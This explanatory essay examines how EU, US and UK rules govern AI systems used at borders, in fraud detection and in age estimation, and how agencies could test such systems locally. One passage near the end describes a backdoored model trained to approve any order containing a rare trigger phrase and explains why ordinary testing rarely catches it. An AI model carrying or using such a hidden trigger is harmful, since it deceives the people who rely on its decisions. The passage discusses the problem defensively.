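The European Union, the United States and Britain all have rules for public agencies that use AI at the border, but none sets a maximum rate of false alarms. An agency can therefore obey the law and still use a system that is wrong about most of the people it flags. To find out whether a system is good enough, the agency has to test it on its own cases.

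### Who answers for a repurposed model?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as *high-risk*. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, the company or agency that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An organisation that only uses the system is a *deployer* and has fewer duties.

Under Article 25, someone who gives a general system a high-risk purpose can become its provider. If an agency uses an ordinary chatbot to judge whether asylum seekers are telling the truth, the agency has to manage the risks, document how the system works, arrange human oversight and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most border systems, the provider assesses compliance itself, without an outside inspector.

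The agency may know little about how the chatbot's developer trained it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists what the original provider must give the new one, including technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An agency that ignores such a statement takes on a provider's duties without the developer's help.

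A separate paragraph of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or other component for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. Free open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but general-purpose models are not. An agency that builds on a downloadable model such as Qwen3 would therefore seem to need an agreement with Alibaba, which has little reason to negotiate with everyone who downloads its files.

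### Which border systems are high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. In migration and border control, it covers lie detectors, assessments of the risk a person poses, help with examining asylum and visa applications, and systems that detect or identify people, except those that verify travel documents. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives examples.

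| System | Status |
|---|---|
| Risk score that sends a traveller to a second check | High-risk |
| Signals about whether an asylum seeker's account is credible | High-risk |
| Speech analysis that suggests a region of origin | High-risk |
| Live face recognition at a border crossing | High-risk |
| Neutral interview summaries, transcripts and translations | Exempt as preparatory work |
| Highlighting word-for-word differences between two statements | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
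| Migration forecasts that identify nobody | Not on the list |

These examples are guidance, not law. The Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft in July 2026, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

The exemption for summaries depends on the system's purpose, not its error rate, so a tool that produced as many faulty summaries as the Home Office's could still be exempt in an EU country. The European Commission would withdraw the exemption from a system that adds information the applicant never gave, but it doesn't mention omissions, which officials are less likely to notice.

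Two exempt programs could also do harm together. If a translation program changes "I" to "we" in one of an applicant's two statements, a second program could highlight the difference, and an official might take it for a contradiction. The Commission treats some combinations of harmless components as high-risk when their joint purpose is to assess the risk a person poses. A regulator could reason similarly about these two programs, but the examples don't make clear whether this combination would be high-risk.

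They don't settle the status of facial age estimation either. An official who uses an age estimate to decide how to treat an asylum seeker relies on it much as they would on speech analysis. Age estimation would therefore probably be high-risk in the EU, though the Act doesn't bind the Home Office.

### What about fraud and network intrusions?

Annex III covers software that assesses people's creditworthiness, but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. A bank that uses a language model only to detect payment fraud therefore has no high-risk duties, even if the model blocks many honest customers. Public benefits are different because Annex III separately lists systems that authorities use to decide who is eligible for them.

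Most intrusion detectors also fall outside the high-risk rules. The high-risk list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, exclude components used solely for cybersecurity.

This is easier to defend for intrusion detection than for bank fraud detection, because an employer bears most of the consequences of its own false alarms and a bank doesn't. EU data protection law gives the bank's customers some protection by restricting fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects.

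### Two reviewers and a closed register

The Act requires extra checks for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face in a crowd. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent and trained people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can drop this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

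In the earlier border example, a second independent reviewer prevented most of the wrong identifications for little extra work, though the agency missed a few more wanted people. A country that uses the exception should have to explain why requiring a second reviewer is disproportionate. The exception removes only that requirement, and the Act's general duty of human oversight still applies.

Providers must also register high-risk systems in an EU database. Most of it is public, but entries about law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, so travellers can't use it to find out which system assessed them. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request documents they need for their work from the national regulator.

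### The delay

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. EU lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

Some border systems have even longer to comply. The high-risk duties generally apply to a system already in use when they begin only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that introduces a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the duties apply.

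Other laws apply in the meantime. According to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, border systems must also follow the procedural rules in EU visa and asylum law.

### The United States and Britain

The main US federal policy is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system.

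An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements in writing after finding that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. An immigration agency under pressure to make arrests could be tempted to use the second ground. Agencies must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary, so outsiders can at least learn that they exist.

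The meaning of "principal basis" is also open to argument. A program that sorts tips may determine which ones an officer reads, but the agency can say that the officer's judgement is the basis for any action.

Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, where the public can learn which tools exist, such as the Department of Homeland Security's tip-sorting and translation tools, and which checks the agency has completed. Agencies don't have to include a tool's false positive rate, which someone wrongly flagged would most want to know.

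Britain has no general AI law, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 regulates significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". People affected must be able to learn about the decision, respond to it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The Home Office says its officers will make the final decision on age, so these safeguards may not apply. That depends on whether officers really assess each case, and experiments on automation bias are a reason to check.

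Equality law may require more. In the Bridges case in 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data secret, but that didn't excuse the police from checking. The ruling supports testing such software for bias by group before a public body uses it.

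British government departments must also publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, with exceptions for matters such as national security. The records describe each tool's purpose, data and human oversight, but like the American inventories, they don't have to include an error rate for each group.

### What developers allow

OpenAI bans automating high-stakes decisions without human review, but a border agency can use the model if a person reviews the decisions. The ban therefore might not count as the clear statement that frees a developer from helping a new provider under Article 25. Anthropic's September 2025 policy is stricter in some areas. It prohibits predictive policing and tracking people without their consent, including by face recognition, though the company can make exceptions for selected government customers.

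Such policies are limited because the developer can change them, may not know what a customer does through another company's software, and loses money if it cuts off a large customer. Alibaba released Qwen3 under a licence that doesn't restrict its uses, so an agency that downloads it isn't bound by a usage policy.

### Do commercial models meet safety-critical standards?

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power often have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. They can't rely on a supplier's promise that it is safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that developers of commercial general-purpose models have replaced such methods with weaker ones. The paper is about military use, like their earlier paper with Whittaker.

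Their first objection is that general tests can't show that a model is fit for a particular job. Aviation authorities approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, not "vehicles" in general. Similarly, a model's scores on puzzles are poor evidence that it can identify military targets.

The second is that nobody can fully trace what went into a commercial model. In safety-critical work, engineers document every part of development so they can check that nobody has tampered with it. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that commercial models learn from web pages of uncertain origin and from the ratings of many unknown workers. An adversary could plant harmful examples in either. They add that a model built only for the military would still be inaccurate, so replacing the supplier wouldn't solve every problem.

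Khlaaf and West also want democratic institutions, not technologists, to decide how much risk is acceptable. They reject average human performance as the standard because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

The first objection applies fully outside the military, as XGBoost's failure to detect attacks on an unfamiliar network shows. The objection about tampering matters most with intruders and organised fraudsters, who have the skill and motive to tamper. It seems less important for age estimation, because a teenager arriving by small boat can't alter Cognitec's photographs.

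The numerical standards transfer less well. Khlaaf and West give the example of *safety integrity levels*, which limit how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. The lowest level allows failures in 1% to 10% of cases. TabM, the best model tested on the IEEE-CIS payments, missed about 24% of the frauds, and the Sydney passport officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs. If these errors count as failures, a purpose-built model and trained staff would fail the standard, as would chatbots. The standard also would not count false alarms.

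That standard seems too strict for card fraud, where a miss costs money and the bank can often refund the customer. It is more reasonable for a decision that could put a child in detention. The argument about human performance should also account for the many mistakes immigration officers already make when judging ages. Software that makes fewer could be an improvement. But Khlaaf and West are right that an average can mislead, since the software's errors may fall mostly on one group that the officers had judged well.

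The alternative is to adapt a commercial model and test it locally. Fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B flag far fewer legitimate orders but also catch fewer frauds. A bank could measure both changes without knowing every web page the model was trained on. A local test also showed that the XGBoost model failed on another network, which full documentation wouldn't have revealed.

A local test is much worse at finding deliberate sabotage than ordinary errors. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to approve any order containing an odd phrase that occurs by chance in one order in a million. A test on 5,000 orders has only about a 0.5% chance of including the phrase, but the attacker can use it every day. Local testing is therefore a good check on ordinary accuracy but only a partial check on security. An adapted commercial model is easiest to justify where the agency can reverse the model's mistakes,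 soon learns the true outcomes and has other defences against attackers.

### Testing one system before use

The Home Office's plan for facial age estimation illustrates what a proper test would involve. The department would first have to define the decision, which is whether officers treat someone without documents as an adult. It would then have to say how much worse it is to treat a child as an adult than the reverse, for example ten times as bad. Following Khlaaf and West's argument, ministers should defend this figure in Parliament before anyone sees the results, because officials could otherwise choose a figure that favours the software.

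The next step is to test the software on photographs of people whose ages officers dispute. The department has too few first-encounter photographs to approve an algorithm, but it could collect more by having the software estimate each new arrival's age without showing officers the result. At the recent rate of assessments, collecting 2,000 cases would take less than four months, and they would include roughly the real proportion of children.

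To establish the true ages, social workers should then assess a random sample of people, not just those who challenge a decision, and the department should check these assessments against any reliable documents that turn up later.

The table shows invented results for 1,200 children and 800 adults. Total harm is 10 for each child treated as an adult plus 1 for each adult treated as a child.

| Who has to judge the person to be an adult | Children treated as adults | Adults treated as children | Total harm |
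|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, under the current rule | 180 | 320 | 2,120 |
| Officers, under a stricter rule | 110 | 430 | 1,530 |
| Officers and the purchased software | 96 | 440 | 1,400 |
| Officers and a simple local model | 102 | 400 | 1,420 |

The purchased software seems to reduce the harm by about a third, but most of this improvement comes from requiring a second judgement, which always makes it harder to treat someone as an adult. This extra caution needs no software, so it is fairer to compare the software with officers who follow a stricter rule. The remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance.

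The department could train the simple local model, which is small, on its own photographs of people with documented ages. This model does almost as well in this example. The department would also know exactly which photographs it was trained on, which would partly answer the objection about traceability. If the two kinds of error were equally harmful, the current rule would be slightly better than adding the purchased software, with 500 errors instead of 536.

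The department should also report errors by age, sex, region and image quality. In the table, officers and the purchased software together misjudge 8% of children. Suppose they misjudge 8 of 50 girls from one region, or 16%. The true rate for such girls could be from about 7% to 29%, so the department couldn't tell whether they are misjudged more often than children overall. If the same 16% came from 400 girls, the range would be about 13% to 20%, and the department would know that they are. It may therefore have to collect extra cases from small groups. To separate the effect of poor photographs from that of illness or exhaustion, it could photograph the same people on the same day with its usual camera and a better one.

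In the EU, the Omnibus allows an agency to use sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. It doesn't oblige users to look for bias.

The department should follow the silent run with a small trial, because a silent run can't show how officers would react to the estimates. In the trial, a random half of cases should come with an estimate. If officers with the estimates treat more children as adults than those without, the software has failed, even if its own error rate looked good. Nobody should be moved to adult accommodation because of an estimate until social workers have checked the cases in the trial.

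The department should decide in advance when it would stop using the software. Suppose it accepts a system that treats at most 10% of children as adults. Each month it checks a random sample of 100 children and suspends the software if 17 or more were misjudged. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of a needless suspension in any month is about 2%. If the rate has risen to 20%, the chance of a suspension in the first month is about 81%. With a limit below 17, the department would catch problems sooner but suspend the software needlessly more often.

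Every update to the software requires another test, because a new version can be better on average but worse for some people. Suppose an update corrects the results for 60 children in the test set but misjudges 40 whom the old version got right. The average improves, but if 35 of those 40 are from East Africa, the department shouldn't install it. The supplier must never receive the test photographs, since it could train on them. The department should also keep adding photographs of recent arrivals so that the test set still resembles the people its officers meet.
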